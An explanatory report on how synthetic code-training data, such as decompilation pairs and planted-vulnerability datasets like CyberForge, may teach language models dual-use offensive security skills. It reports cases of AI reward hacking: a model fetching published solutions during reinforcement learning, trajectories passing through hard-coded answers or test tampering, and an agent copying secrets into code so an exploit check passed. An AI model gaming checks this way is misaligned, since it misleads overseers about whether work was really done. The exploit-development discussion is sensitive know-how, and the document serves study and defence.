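# Hazardous skills that AI models acquire from harmless synthetic training data

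## How harmless training data can teach a dual-use skill

Large language models that write and analyse software learn partly from synthetic data, meaning training material produced by a program or another model. Developers make most of this data for ordinary purposes, such as training models to repair broken code, recover readable source code from compiled programs, or help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Some of the resulting abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm, and the developer may not have intended to train the harmful side. It is hard to determine how often this happens, how large the effect is, and whether developers could predict it, because a modern model goes through several kinds of training that all affect the same final test scores.

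### How developers train a code model

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust these numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text in an enormous, unlabeled collection of web pages and source code. The model picks up syntax, idioms and much incidental knowledge, including whatever the collection contains about security. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, often followed by reinforcement learning. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, which repeats the prediction exercise on a narrower mix of text. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2026) describes a mid-training run on trillions of text fragments, about 600 billion of them from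 whole code repositories. The resulting model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter it.

Fine-tuning for this kind of work relies on trajectories, which are records of a model attempting a task, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, the errors it got and the edits it made. A developer has a strong "teacher" model attempt many tasks, throws out the bad attempts and trains the new model to reproduce the rest. The Qwen team used one of its own older, larger models as the teacher and filtered out attempts that failed, never finished or contained malformed tool calls.

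Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't use a teacher. The model makes its own attempts, an automatic check decides which ones succeeded, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Older methods scored attempts with a second model trained on human preferences, but *Agent-RLVR* (2025) explains that this method uses a grader or a set of unit tests (small programs that check other programs). *ExecCritic* (2026) notes that fine-tuning reproduces behaviour found in fixed teacher trajectories, while execution rewards separate valid from invalid attempts by the student itself. The model can learn unintended behaviour this way because nobody specifies how it should pass the check. In the Qwen team's runs, the model learned, without any example to copy, to fetch published solutions from the internet instead of working them out, even though the team had already removed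 the obvious traces of those solutions.

Developers generate data because the material they need is scarce. Public repositories are full of finished code but contain very few records of someone working towards it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT team, 2026) attributes the limits of the team's coding model less to the model's size than to a shortage of environments, reliable rewards and good trajectories. Software suits generation unusually well because a computer can run a program and check the outcome. The KwaiKAT team defines a verifiable task as a description, an environment in which the code runs, and a set of tests. An answer is correct if and only if it passes all the tests. The team used automated construction to build more than 100,000 such environments in 12 programming languages. The Qwen team produced about 800,000 tasks with a pipeline that puts bugs into working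 code. The pipeline keeps a bug only if existing tests fail when it is added and pass again when it is removed.

Nobody reads every item in a dataset that large, so developers mostly know what it was made for and how it was filtered. The filters are imperfect. The KwaiKAT team found that some passing trajectories relied on hard-coded answers or tampering with the tests.

### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, and being willing to

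*Software Vulnerability*, an entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. An exploit is the working attack. Getting from a vulnerability to an exploit takes a good deal of work, and *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into three parts: security analysis, which explains the flaw; a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw can be triggered; and the exploit itself, which uses the flaw to achieve a result such as unauthorised access.

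Making a program crash and making it run code of one's choosing are separate skills. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known bugs in the software that runs JavaScript inside the Chrome browser. The eight publicly available models tested in spring 2026 routinely triggered crashes, but only one ran code of its own choosing, and only on one bug. An unreleased model in the same study succeeded far more often, so the gap reflected the skill of those eight models, not a permanent barrier.

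The line between a proof of concept and an exploit is less clear than the definitions suggest, though. Saebo and colleagues asked security experts to grade proofs of concept on a four-level scale, with the top level for those that needed the least work to become weapons. They then gave a model finished proofs and asked for exploits. With top-level proofs, one model's successes rose from 15 to 26 of 27. With proofs one level down, they rose only from 14 to 17 of 24. Training data that stops at the proof of concept may therefore stop far short of exploitation or just before it, depending on the proofs.

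A skill also differs from the disposition to use it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the distinction formal. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity, such as risk aversion, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

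$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)).$$

Success is now highest between $b_l$ and $b_u$, because too little or too much caution can spoil a task. In the experiments, the two measurements together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Five of the seven closed-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every request above the chosen risk threshold, so their failure to produce exploits does not show whether they could. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

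Training data can shift dispositions as well as skills. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on code containing security flaws and found that the models began to behave badly on unrelated prompts. The effect did not appear when the insecure code came with an educational framing. The models presumably got much the same practice in writing flawed code either way, so the framing seems to have changed their disposition while leaving their skill roughly the same. The EU's code of practice makes a similar distinction, requiring providers to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

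### Three senses of "unintended"

In the plainest sense, an unintended skill is one that the training did not target. People often also use "unintended" to mean that nobody foresaw the skill or that nobody wanted it.

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair broken programs, and the model also gets better at spotting security flaws. The developer didn't target that skill, since no training task required it. But the developer's security staff may have foreseen it in a memo before training began, and the developer may want it because customers like to have their flaws found. If the model also gets better at building exploits, the developer may not want that improvement, even though it was just as foreseeable.

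Real cases mix the senses too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer that kept collections of exploits and malware source code out of its training data, then ran 50 offensive security challenges on the finished model anyway. It judged the model's autonomous offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded". The developer had tried not to train the skill and plainly did not want much of it, but it took the possibility seriously enough to test for it. (Testing for something is weaker than predicting it, of course.)

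Calling a dual-use skill learned from harmless data an accident hides the difference between a developer who could not have foreseen it and one who foresaw and accepted it. Whether the developer targeted, foresaw or wanted the skill are separate questions that need different evidence. The training data and rewards show what the developer targeted. Evidence of foresight must predate the result, as a forecast or a planned test would. What the developer wanted is harder to establish, and the best guide is often what it did after learning of the skill.

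### Three routes to the skill

Harmless training data can teach a dual-use skill when a harmless task shares steps with a harmful one. For example, repairing a program and attacking it both begin with reading unfamiliar code, working out which part matters, forming a guess, running the program and trying again when the guess fails. The KwaiKAT team grades its trajectories on exploration, locating the relevant code, verification and recovery from errors. All of these skills would be useful to an attacker, even though the criteria don't include security.

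Shared steps do not guarantee transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by training on another. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems set in different stories, such as ones about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning carried the arithmetic over to a rarely seen kind of story only if the model had seen enough of that kind in pretraining. Transfer failed when this exposure was zero or 0.1 per cent, but worked well at 1 per cent. This was a toy experiment, but a real code model's pretraining data almost certainly includes security material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits large training datasets with making AI systems particularly good at finding vulnerabilities in publicly available code. However, *Feyospace-v1*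 (2026) reports that the effects of coding-oriented training after pretraining on performance on security challenges ranged from substantial harm to clear improvement.

Harmless data may also raise offensive skill by improving general abilities such as reasoning, persistence or the handling of long tasks. Jelodar, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis*, cite earlier work finding that training on code improved reasoning as well as programming. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a common factor behind models' scores on every benchmark they examined, much like the general factor in human intelligence tests. But that study compared different models, and models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others partly because they are larger. It does not follow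 that raising one skill in a given model raises the rest. If general ability is the main route, developers cannot trace the offensive skill to any particular part of the data, and the skill comes with the general ability that customers pay for.

The remaining route is defence data, which may also teach offensive skills, because a model that learns to recognise a planted flaw has learned what flaws look like. The Qwen team, for instance, included tasks in which the model repairs vulnerabilities. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a study of how to handle hazardous knowledge inside models, found harmless security knowledge so close to the hazardous kind that the researchers added a set of harmless security text to stop the model from refusing too much. Defence data should be the easiest route to foresee, since somebody chose security as the subject, whereas the description of a dataset that teaches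 a hazardous skill through shared steps may give no hint of it.

### Telling the routes apart

The routes can operate together, and all of them raise scores on offensive tests. A developer can tell them apart with an ablation, which means retraining the model without one component of the data and measuring offensive skill and general skill in both versions, before and after the training in question. General skill here means ability in areas far from the component's subject, such as mathematics or general knowledge.

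| Main route | Offensive skill without the component | General skill without the component |
|---|---|---|
| Shared steps | Falls when ordinary coding tasks go, mostly on challenges that use the same steps | Falls little |
| General ability | Falls about as far as the drop in general skill would predict | Falls clearly |
| Defence data | Falls when the security examples go, and much less when ordinary code goes | Falls little |

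The developer has to replace whatever it removes with an equal amount of neutral material, or the ablated model will simply have had less training. It also needs to measure general ability alongside offensive skill. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes training in secure coding that also raised scores on a general software engineering benchmark, a gain that security results alone would not have shown. *Mark, Don't Erase* offers a useful example by plotting hazard against ability in computer security, computer science in general, and general knowledge, which are progressively further from the hazard.

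Full ablations of large models are expensive because each one requires another training run. Data attribution, which estimates how much particular training data contributed to a skill, is partly an attempt to avoid those extra runs. Outsiders usually have only a score before training and a higher score after it, and many things besides a new skill can raise a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Tests record only performance. For example, the Qwen team raised its model's score on a standard repair benchmark by training on more varied formats for calling tools, while keeping the amount of data fixed. In Lee and Brumley's tests, the one public model that ran its own code did so only inside its maker's own software. A model can also score higher on offensive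 tests with no change in skill because it refuses less or has found a shortcut to the answers.

Even when a gain in skill is real, its cause can be unclear. The Qwen team's coding model scored 83.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 69.6 for a general model built on the same pretrained base. The team's explanation, that reasoning learned from code carried over to mathematics, may be right. But the coding model's mid-training data also included web pages from mathematical sources, and the two finished models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of code from the effect of more mathematics.

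In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced transfer only when pretraining had laid a small foundation. Removing either stage would have eliminated most of the improvement, so an ablation of either one would have made that stage look like the cause. When a skill arises this way, there may be no single answer to how much of it came from the synthetic data, and the same dataset could have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

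## Decompilation: training models to recover source code from compiled programs

Decompilation training data is harmless in itself. Each example pairs a piece of a compiled program with the source code it came from, without identifying flaws in the code or explaining how to exploit them. But anyone looking for vulnerabilities in software with no published source also has to turn compiled code back into something readable. Decompilation is therefore a good way to test whether harmless tasks teach harmful skills through shared steps.

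### What compilation discards

A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. The processor doesn't need variable names, custom data types or neatly nested loops, so the compiler discards them. It may also change the program to make it faster, for example by copying one function's code into another or deleting code that has no effect. In *SoK*, an October 2026 review of source recovery with language models, Kohli, Lee and colleagues point out that many different source programs can compile to the same instructions. No tool can therefore determine for certain which one the programmer wrote. The practical goal is readable code that behaves like the original.

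Traditional decompilers, such as Ghidra (from the US National Security Agency) and the commercial IDA Pro, follow hand-written rules. They convert a compiled program into assembly, a text listing of the processor's instructions, and then into C-like pseudo-code, which often has meaningless names and hard-to-follow jumps. A language model can instead learn from examples to recover source code from either the assembly or the pseudo-code.

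These examples are easy to make. A developer compiles public source code and keeps both versions. The source is the correct answer, so nobody has to label it. Changing the compiler's settings yields more examples from the same source. For *The CodeInverter Suite*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled 1.2 million C functions in 32-bit and 64-bit versions at four levels of optimisation. The finished dataset has 8.69 million examples out of a possible 9.6 million. Security labels are much harder to obtain. For *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) assembled about 59,000 matched pairs with labels for known flaws, and only about 3,800 were vulnerable.

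Most reasons for wanting a decompiler are mundane. A company may need to fix an old program after losing its source code. *SCRIBE* (2026) describes a tool for this, which its developers tested by patching real vulnerabilities through decompiled code. Compiler researchers study decompilation as a hard translation problem in its own right, as in the survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026). Malware analysts need to recover source code because they rarely have the attacker's original. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues trained a decompiler on malware for this purpose in *LLM4CodeRE* (2026), so their dataset is a poor example of harmless data.

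### From LLM4Decompile to repeated correction

This line of published research began in 2024 with LLM4Decompile, by Tan and colleagues. The survey *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) calls LLM4Decompile the first series of open-source language models trained for decompilation. In 2025 Tan and other colleagues published Decompile-Bench, a collection of two million pairs of compiled functions and their source code from openly licensed C and C++ projects, and trained LLM4Decompile further on such pairs. The CodeInverter dataset is about four times as large, and each example also includes a map of the possible paths through the function and a table of the data it uses. The larger of the two models trained on this dataset has 6.7 billion parameters.

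The main measure in this work is re-executability. A recovered function passes if it compiles and gives the expected outputs on test inputs.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added repeated correction in *AutoDecompiler*, which came from the same laboratory as CodeInverter. They used most of the CodeInverter data for ordinary fine-tuning and set aside 10,000 examples for reinforcement learning, with automatic checks on whether the recovered code compiled and behaved correctly. The model gets up to three attempts at each function, and between attempts it receives the compiler's errors or the tests it failed. In one example, the original function fills a list that starts with its input and goes up in twos, so an input of 3 should give 3, 5, 7. The model's first version was readable and compiled, but it returned 3, 7, 9. After seeing the failed test, the model found the right formula.

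The table below gives re-executability in per cent, averaged over four optimisation levels. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of 164 and 974 small programming tasks, originally written in Python and rewritten in C for this purpose. The LLM4Decompile figure comes from the CodeInverter team's run of that model, and the rest come from the AutoDecompiler paper.

| Decompiler | Starts from | HumanEval | MBPP |
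|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | compiled program | 14.5 | 9.3 |
| LLM4Decompile, 6.7 billion parameters | assembly | 30.9 | not reported |
| The same, trained further on Decompile-Bench | assembly | 39.5 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.6 (general-purpose) | assembly | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| CodeInverter, 6.7 billion | assembly | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7 billion | assembly | 79.3 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (general-purpose) | pseudo-code | 72.0 | 60.7 |
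| DeepSeek-V4 in a repair loop | pseudo-code | 83.5 | 67.4 |
| AutoDecompiler, 6.7 billion | pseudo-code | 94.1 | 64.8 |

The scores have clearly risen a lot, but the HumanEval results probably overstate AutoDecompiler's performance, because Liu and colleagues used HumanEval to choose some of their training settings. MBPP is more reliable for this comparison. On MBPP, DeepSeek-V4 did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter AutoDecompiler when both could use compiler errors and test results.

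The AutoDecompiler paper also compares the model before and after training, with three attempts allowed for every version. Starting from pseudo-code, the 6.7-billion-parameter base model scored 55.0 per cent on HumanEval. Fine-tuning raised this to 72.8 and reinforcement learning to 94.1. On MBPP, the score rose from 49.7 to 62.2 with fine-tuning and to 64.8 with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning added 21 points on HumanEval but under 3 on MBPP. The skill was also tied to the tools used in training. The HumanEval score fell from 94.1 to 50.6 when the model was given pseudo-code from Ghidra instead of IDA Pro.

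On a readability index that scores features of the code's structure, IDA Pro's output averaged 37 out of 100 on HumanEval. CodeInverter's output averaged 70 and AutoDecompiler's 69 when both models started from assembly. Making AutoDecompiler more than twenty times larger made the recovered code more likely to work but left its readability almost unchanged.

### What re-executability measures

A re-executability score depends heavily on which functions are tested. The CodeInverter paper also reports results on ExeBench, a set of C functions taken from real projects. On 64-bit programs there, output from Ghidra, the older rule-based decompiler, passed 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.1 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter CodeInverter model, although the model had scored higher than Ghidra on HumanEval. LLM4Decompile scored 18.0 per cent on ExeBench, down from 30.9 on HumanEval.

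Kohli and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five optimisation settings, with and without the names that a compiler can leave in a program. They tested eight published methods on the resulting 45,000 samples (AutoDecompiler and CodeInverter were not among them). The best method, Agent4Decompile, reached 58 per cent re-executability, and the second-best reached 35 per cent. LLM4Decompile scored 26 per cent when it started from Ghidra's pseudo-code and 5 per cent when it started from assembly. The 5 per cent score is a harsh measure of the model, which had trained on only one of the nine processor types.

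Agent4Decompile involves no decompilation training. It has a general-purpose model, in this comparison an open-weight one with 31 billion parameters, repeatedly repair code using feedback from a compiler and tests. *CHISEL-ing Back Source Code with AI-enabled Iterative Recovery* (2026) reports a similar gap on 120 functions, with 79.8 per cent for its own repair loop and 17.0 per cent for a later LLM4Decompile model. So decompilation data is one way to get the skill, but a capable general model with good feedback can do without it. Agent4Decompile's output was barely more readable than the pseudo-code it started from, however, and Kohli and colleagues attribute this to the defensive code that models add to get past the compiler.

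Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the recovered code is equivalent to the original, since tests cover only some inputs. *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) describes a system that searches for further inputs on which the two programs still differ. In *Recompilation Is Not Enough* (2026), 91 of 104 whole programs from a standard Unix toolkit compiled and passed their tests after repair, which the paper treats as limited evidence, not proof. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) uses a more practical measure, the number of rounds of repair the code needs before it compiles, up to a limit of 50.

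Some papers define re-executability more loosely. Jelodar and colleagues report 86 per cent for their malware decompiler, but they count any program that compiles and runs within set limits, even if its output is wrong, so their figure can't be compared with the others.

### The evidence on security skill

Companies sell a lot of software without its source code, and the small programs inside routers and other devices usually come without it too. A decompiler helps both analysts checking a supplier's product and attackers looking for a way in. Both want the recovered code to match the original, including its flaws. When the CodeInverter team had a language model decompile a program with a known vulnerability, the same vulnerability appeared in the recovered code. Kohli and colleagues list theft of intellectual property and evasion of software licences among the possible misuses. Anthropic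 blocks vulnerability searches in compiled programs.

The security use was foreseen. The AutoDecompiler paper lists vulnerability discovery in its opening sentence as one of the tasks that decompilation serves. The skill is unintended only in the narrow sense that the training rewarded the model for producing valid, faithful code and not for spotting flaws.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how well a model finds or exploits vulnerabilities before and after decompilation training. AutoDecompiler's before-and-after comparison covers only re-executability. Kohli and colleagues catalogued 53 measures from 22 papers, and a handful concern security. For example, some researchers ran an automatic flaw detector over the recovered code, and others checked whether an exploit still triggered. But Kohli and colleagues class these as measures of similarity to the original program. They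 show whether the flaws survived decompilation, not whether the model could have found them. Two of the three methods tested this way also used off-the-shelf models, so their results could not have shown the effect of decompilation training.

Grasso and colleagues trained one model to decompile and another to flag vulnerable functions, then tested the pair on over a thousand functions from unfamiliar projects, 3 per cent of them vulnerable. The detector found 4 per cent of the vulnerable functions when Ghidra was the decompiler and 28 per cent with the trained decompiler, though only about one in seven of the functions it flagged in the second case was vulnerable. These percentages are based on only a few dozen vulnerable functions, and Ghidra was probably at a disadvantage because it had to work from isolated fragments instead of whole programs. It is still plausible that the trained decompiler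 helps the detector. A separate model trained to find flaws directly in assembly found none.

This gain came from access to the code, since the detector was the same model throughout. But two other results suggest that access wasn't the main obstacle. The detector did almost exactly as well on the recovered code as on the true source, and its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were right, didn't improve significantly when the recovered code was closer to the source. A better decompiler would apparently have helped this detector little. However, the detector had only 140 million parameters, and a stronger model might make better use of the same code.

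*C-ing Clearly* (Poncu, Pintilie et al., 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after test. It fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a larger model's explanations of assembly code. Before fine-tuning, the small model's F1 score for naming the flaws in unseen assembly was 3.1 out of 100. The score rose to 4.9 when the larger model wrote its explanations from the assembly alone, and to 9.9 when it also had the matching C source. A version that first worked through the source reached 12.8.

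The developers set out to train a better flaw detector, and the training explanations named the known flaws, so none of this is a side effect. The increase from 4.9 to 9.9 is more interesting, because both training sets used the same flaw labels and differed in whether the large model could consult the source. Matched source and assembly seem to have helped the smaller model understand compiled code and, as a result, find flaws in it. The effect was fragile, though. In a repeat with a 14-billion-parameter model, the version without the source did better, 21.4 against 18.5, until the researchers removed explanations that had missed the known flaws. The version with the source then led by 24.0 to 21.8.

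Poncu and colleagues also trained models on summaries of assembly code without security analysis. Those models would have been a much better test of the side effect, but the paper reports flaw-detection scores only for the models trained on labelled flaws.

The claim that decompilation training makes a model better at attacking software therefore rests on steps the two tasks share, not on a measured gain. Decompiling a program and hunting for flaws in a closed one both require following values through long runs of instructions and working out what a piece of memory holds. AutoDecompiler's training also gives it practice in running code, comparing the result with the expected one and revising its guess. But finding a flaw also requires judging which behaviour the programmer failed to guard against, and a decompiler can reproduce a faulty line perfectly without identifying the fault.

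Researchers could test the claim directly on small models by scoring a base model and the decompiler trained from it on the same security challenges. AutoDecompiler and its base models are all public. The largest commercial models are harder to test this way. GPT-5.6 is not a specialised decompiler, but it came within about two points of CodeInverter on both benchmarks in the table. Much of the skill may therefore come with general coding ability, and removing the decompilation data might change little.

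## Planted vulnerabilities: data made to train defenders

In vulnerability injection, developers add a known flaw to sound code and use the result as a labelled example for training or testing defensive tools. Decompilation data contains no labelled flaws, so any flaw-finding skill it teaches is a by-product. Any gain in offensive skill should be easier to foresee with vulnerability injection, because the data is about flaws, but nobody seems to have measured the gain for either kind of data.

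### Why defenders lack examples

Software projects publish many security fixes, but the code just before a fix is an unreliable example of a flaw, because a change labelled as a security fix often includes unrelated tidying or isn't a security fix at all. Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, cite earlier findings that 20 to 71 per cent of the labels in widely used collections are wrong. They merged seven public collections containing about 305,000 pairs of flawed and fixed functions. Only a third of the pairs remained after they removed duplicates and pairs whose two versions were identical. Some dangerous flaws were also very rare in the merged collection, which had just 21 examples of passwords or keys written directly into the code.

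Models trained on poor data learn the quirks of that data. One model trained on BigVul, a popular dataset, was right on 78 per cent of held-back BigVul examples but only 52 per cent of an independent test where guessing would score 50. In a later version of the study, Li and colleagues also tested models trained on a dataset that contrasts flawed functions with unrelated sound ones, and these scored above 96 per cent on their own dataset but about 50 per cent on the independent test. They had apparently learned to recognise risky-looking code but not to tell flawed code from its repaired version.

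Planting flaws avoids much of this trouble. The developer knows what the flaw is, still has the sound version for comparison, and can make more of the rare kinds. *AVIATOR* (Lbath, Amini and colleagues, 2025) used a group of AI agents to plant flaws in individual C and C++ functions. A formal verification tool or human experts then checked samples of the results and found the intended flaw in 91 to 95 per cent of them.

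Planted flaws helped defenders modestly. The AVIATOR team added 5,000 of them to the training data of small flaw detectors and reported an average relative rise of 21.8 per cent in F1 score. The detectors still scored only 13 to 23 out of 100, and scores barely changed for two of the eight combinations of detector and dataset.

Li and colleagues reported a larger gain. They added 100 synthetic flaws for each of 25 dangerous weakness types to the training data, and their detector's accuracy rose from 0.767 to 0.874. A language model wrote the flawed functions from scratch instead of planting flaws in existing code. The same model also wrote part of the test set, which may have inflated the result. The later version of the study used a different detector and reported the two parts of the test separately. Accuracy rose from 0.785 to 0.888 on synthetic code and about half as much, from 0.881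 to 0.932, on real code.

### CyberForge

A model that has only a single function can't learn to repair software by running it. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, August 2026) extended the approach to whole programs. Its stated purpose is to help defenders, who have to protect an entire codebase while an attacker needs only one weakness and can keep trying. Most earlier collections of runnable flaws came from public vulnerability reports, so they could grow only as fast as people found and disclosed real flaws.

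Each CyberForge example consists of an open-source C or C++ project with a planted flaw, an environment in which the project builds and runs, the project's own tests, and an input that triggers the flaw. Planting a flaw changes a median of two lines. The finished collection has 1,034 flaws in 80 projects. The flaws cover 63 categories of weakness, but memory errors, such as reading past the end of a stored block of data, dominate.

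In each example, the altered program must still pass all of the project's tests, and the triggering input must set off the flaw in the altered program but not in the original. The first condition reverses the usual rule for bugs introduced for coding practice, which must make a test fail. A serious vulnerability can remain in real software for years because normal use doesn't reveal it.

Only about 6 per cent of the team's 16,172 attempts met both conditions. Attempts failed most often because the triggering input didn't work. In one experiment, a simplified version of the system produced changes that compiled and passed the project's tests 68 per cent of the time, but it produced no valid examples. This suggests that proving a flaw matters is much harder than writing code that looks flawed.

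It's less clear how closely the planted flaws resemble real ones. The team compared the sizes of the edits using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

$$D = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)|,$$

which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions $F$ and $G$, and is 0 when they are identical. For the number of functions an edit touches, the distance between planted and real flaws was 0.165, smaller than the 0.190 between two collections of real flaws. But the planted flaws did worse than that baseline on the number of files touched (0.123 against 0.065) and on the number of separate blocks of changed lines (0.243 against 0.205). None of these measures captures whether a planted flaw is as hard to understand as a real one.

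Two teacher models tried to repair the planted flaws, and the team trained student models on the trajectories that succeeded. The students were three sizes of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google DeepMind. The teachers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the largest student, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, which therefore also learned from its own successes. Producing the examples and trajectories cost about $1,000.

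The main test was SEC-bench, which H. Lee and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 300 real flaws from C and C++ projects and has two tasks: producing an input that triggers a flaw and writing a patch that removes it. Lbath and colleagues used the patching task on 150 of the flaws. They also tested patching on PatchEval, a set of 230 disclosed vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, none of which appear in the training data. The table gives the percentage of flaws repaired. For PatchEval, it uses the stricter of the benchmark's two criteria.

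| Test | Student | Before training | Taught by Gemma 4 31B | Taught by GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | Gemma 4 E4B (smallest) | 6.0 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| SEC-bench | Gemma 4 12B | 8.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| SEC-bench | Gemma 4 31B | 58.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |
| PatchEval | Gemma 4 E4B | 2.6 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| PatchEval | Gemma 4 12B | 3.9 | 6.1 | 12.8 |
| PatchEval | Gemma 4 31B | 12.2 | 12.4 | 14.8 |

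On SEC-bench, all six combinations of student and teacher improved, by 3.3 to 14.7 points. The best student reached 72.7 per cent, close to the 74.0 per cent of its teacher, GPT-5.4-mini. The smallest gain, five extra repairs out of 150, could easily be chance, but the largest was 22. The improvement in languages absent from the training data suggests that the students learned more than patterns specific to C code.

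What they learned seems to have depended on their size. The team split each SEC-bench score into two parts:

$$\text{score} = c\,q_v + (1 - c)\,q_u.$$

Here $c$ is the share of tasks in which the model checked its work after editing the code, $q_v$ is its success rate on those tasks, and $q_u$ is its success rate on the rest. Training taught the 12-billion-parameter student to check its edits, raising $c$ from 20.7 to 82.7 per cent, while $q_v$ stayed flat. The student also stopped producing malformed commands, which had spoiled 38 of its attempts. The 31-billion-parameter model already checked its work on 92.7 per cent of tasks before training. Its $q_v$ rose by about 10 points, so it got better at the repairs themselves.

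Much of the smaller model's gain came from a general working habit that would also help it with ordinary bugs. The larger model's gain looks more like better vulnerability repair, though the comparison can't show how much of that is specific to security.

### The triggering input

To show that a planted flaw is real, someone has to produce an input that triggers it. The same input later shows whether a repair has worked, because a properly patched program no longer reacts to it. An attacker also has to trigger a flaw to exploit it, which makes the input the dual-use part of the data. Developers can't simply leave it out, because they would then have much less assurance that the labels are correct.

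CyberForge says in its ethical statement that its inputs show a weakness can be reached but carry no malicious payload. Under the three-part division that Saebo and colleagues use, these inputs are proofs of concept, not exploits. But Saebo and colleagues also found that some proofs of concept are much closer to exploits than others, and CyberForge doesn't grade its inputs on that scale.

For *GraftyVul*, Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) started with real flaws that Nullify, a security company, had found in its clients' software, and planted similar ones in five open-source demonstration programs. Each of the 212 examples comes with a working exploit that reads or alters a secret ordinary users can't access. The examples cover five programming languages and 23 types of weakness.

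The automatic check accepted 301 examples, but human inspection showed that in 89 of them an AI agent had copied the secret into the planted code, where the exploit could read it. Those programs had no real vulnerability, so the team discarded them.

Ram and colleagues used the examples to test Nullify's automatic repair tool, not to train a model. In one case the tool fixed the reported weakness but left a table of secrets open to anyone who requested it, and the exploit revealed the mistake. Other repairs blocked the attack but broke the feature they were meant to protect, and the researchers caught these failures with handwritten tests. Working exploits therefore have a clear defensive use, even though they are the most obviously offensive material in any of these datasets.

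AVIATOR's training examples don't need an input that triggers the flaw, because its detectors only have to judge whether a function is flawed. Without such an input, the evidence for each label is weaker. For large functions taken from real projects, the team had to rely on experts reading a sample of 100.

### What the researchers measured and released

The CyberForge results cover only repair. PatchEval's second criterion tests whether a patch blocks triggering inputs, not whether the model can produce them. SEC-bench, which the team was already using, has a separate task for producing them. The paper gives no scores on that task for the trained models, so it has no before-and-after figure for any offensive skill.

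The AVIATOR team measured a dual-use skill before and after training, but it was a skill they intended to train. Fine-tuning the model that plants the flaws raised its success rate from 85 to 91 per cent on one set of programs. The ability to insert a subtle flaw on request is useful for making training data, but it would also help someone trying to sabotage a project. The paper discusses several limitations of the method, but misuse isn't among them, and the team released its code and datasets publicly.

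The CyberForge team briefly addressed misuse in its ethical statement, acknowledging that training improved the models' cybersecurity capabilities. It argued that the flaws exist only in modified copies of open-source code and that other models already have similar capabilities. The team released its code and data publicly and proposed no limits on access in the statement.

Ram and colleagues also plan to restrict what they release, but to protect Nullify's clients from exposure. They will publish only examples whose original flaw comes from a closed repair request, and only with the client's permission. This does little to keep exploits away from attackers.

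*CyberRepo-10K*, a dataset of 7,670 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, has tighter access controls. Each request is reviewed, and applicants must have an institutional email address and use the data only for non-commercial research. The dataset openly includes exploit techniques, and its stated purpose is to train models to produce proofs of concept as well as to audit code. Reviewing requests makes casual misuse somewhat harder, but it can't control what approved users do after downloading the files.

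### Who gains most

Direct measurements support the case that defenders gain most. Training on CyberForge improved repair in every combination the team tried. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, also used labelled flaws defensively, to train models to write safer code in the first place. Their main measure counts security only to the extent that the code also works. Their method raised this measure by about 10 per cent, whereas earlier methods had lowered it by 14 to 54 per cent, often because they made code safer by stopping it from working.

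The planted flaws also pose little direct danger, because someone who learns to trigger one learns nothing about unknown flaws in software that people use. The best CyberForge student scored slightly below GPT-5.4-mini on SEC-bench and slightly above it on PatchEval (14.8 per cent against 13.0), so it was roughly as good at repair as a model that anyone could already pay to use.

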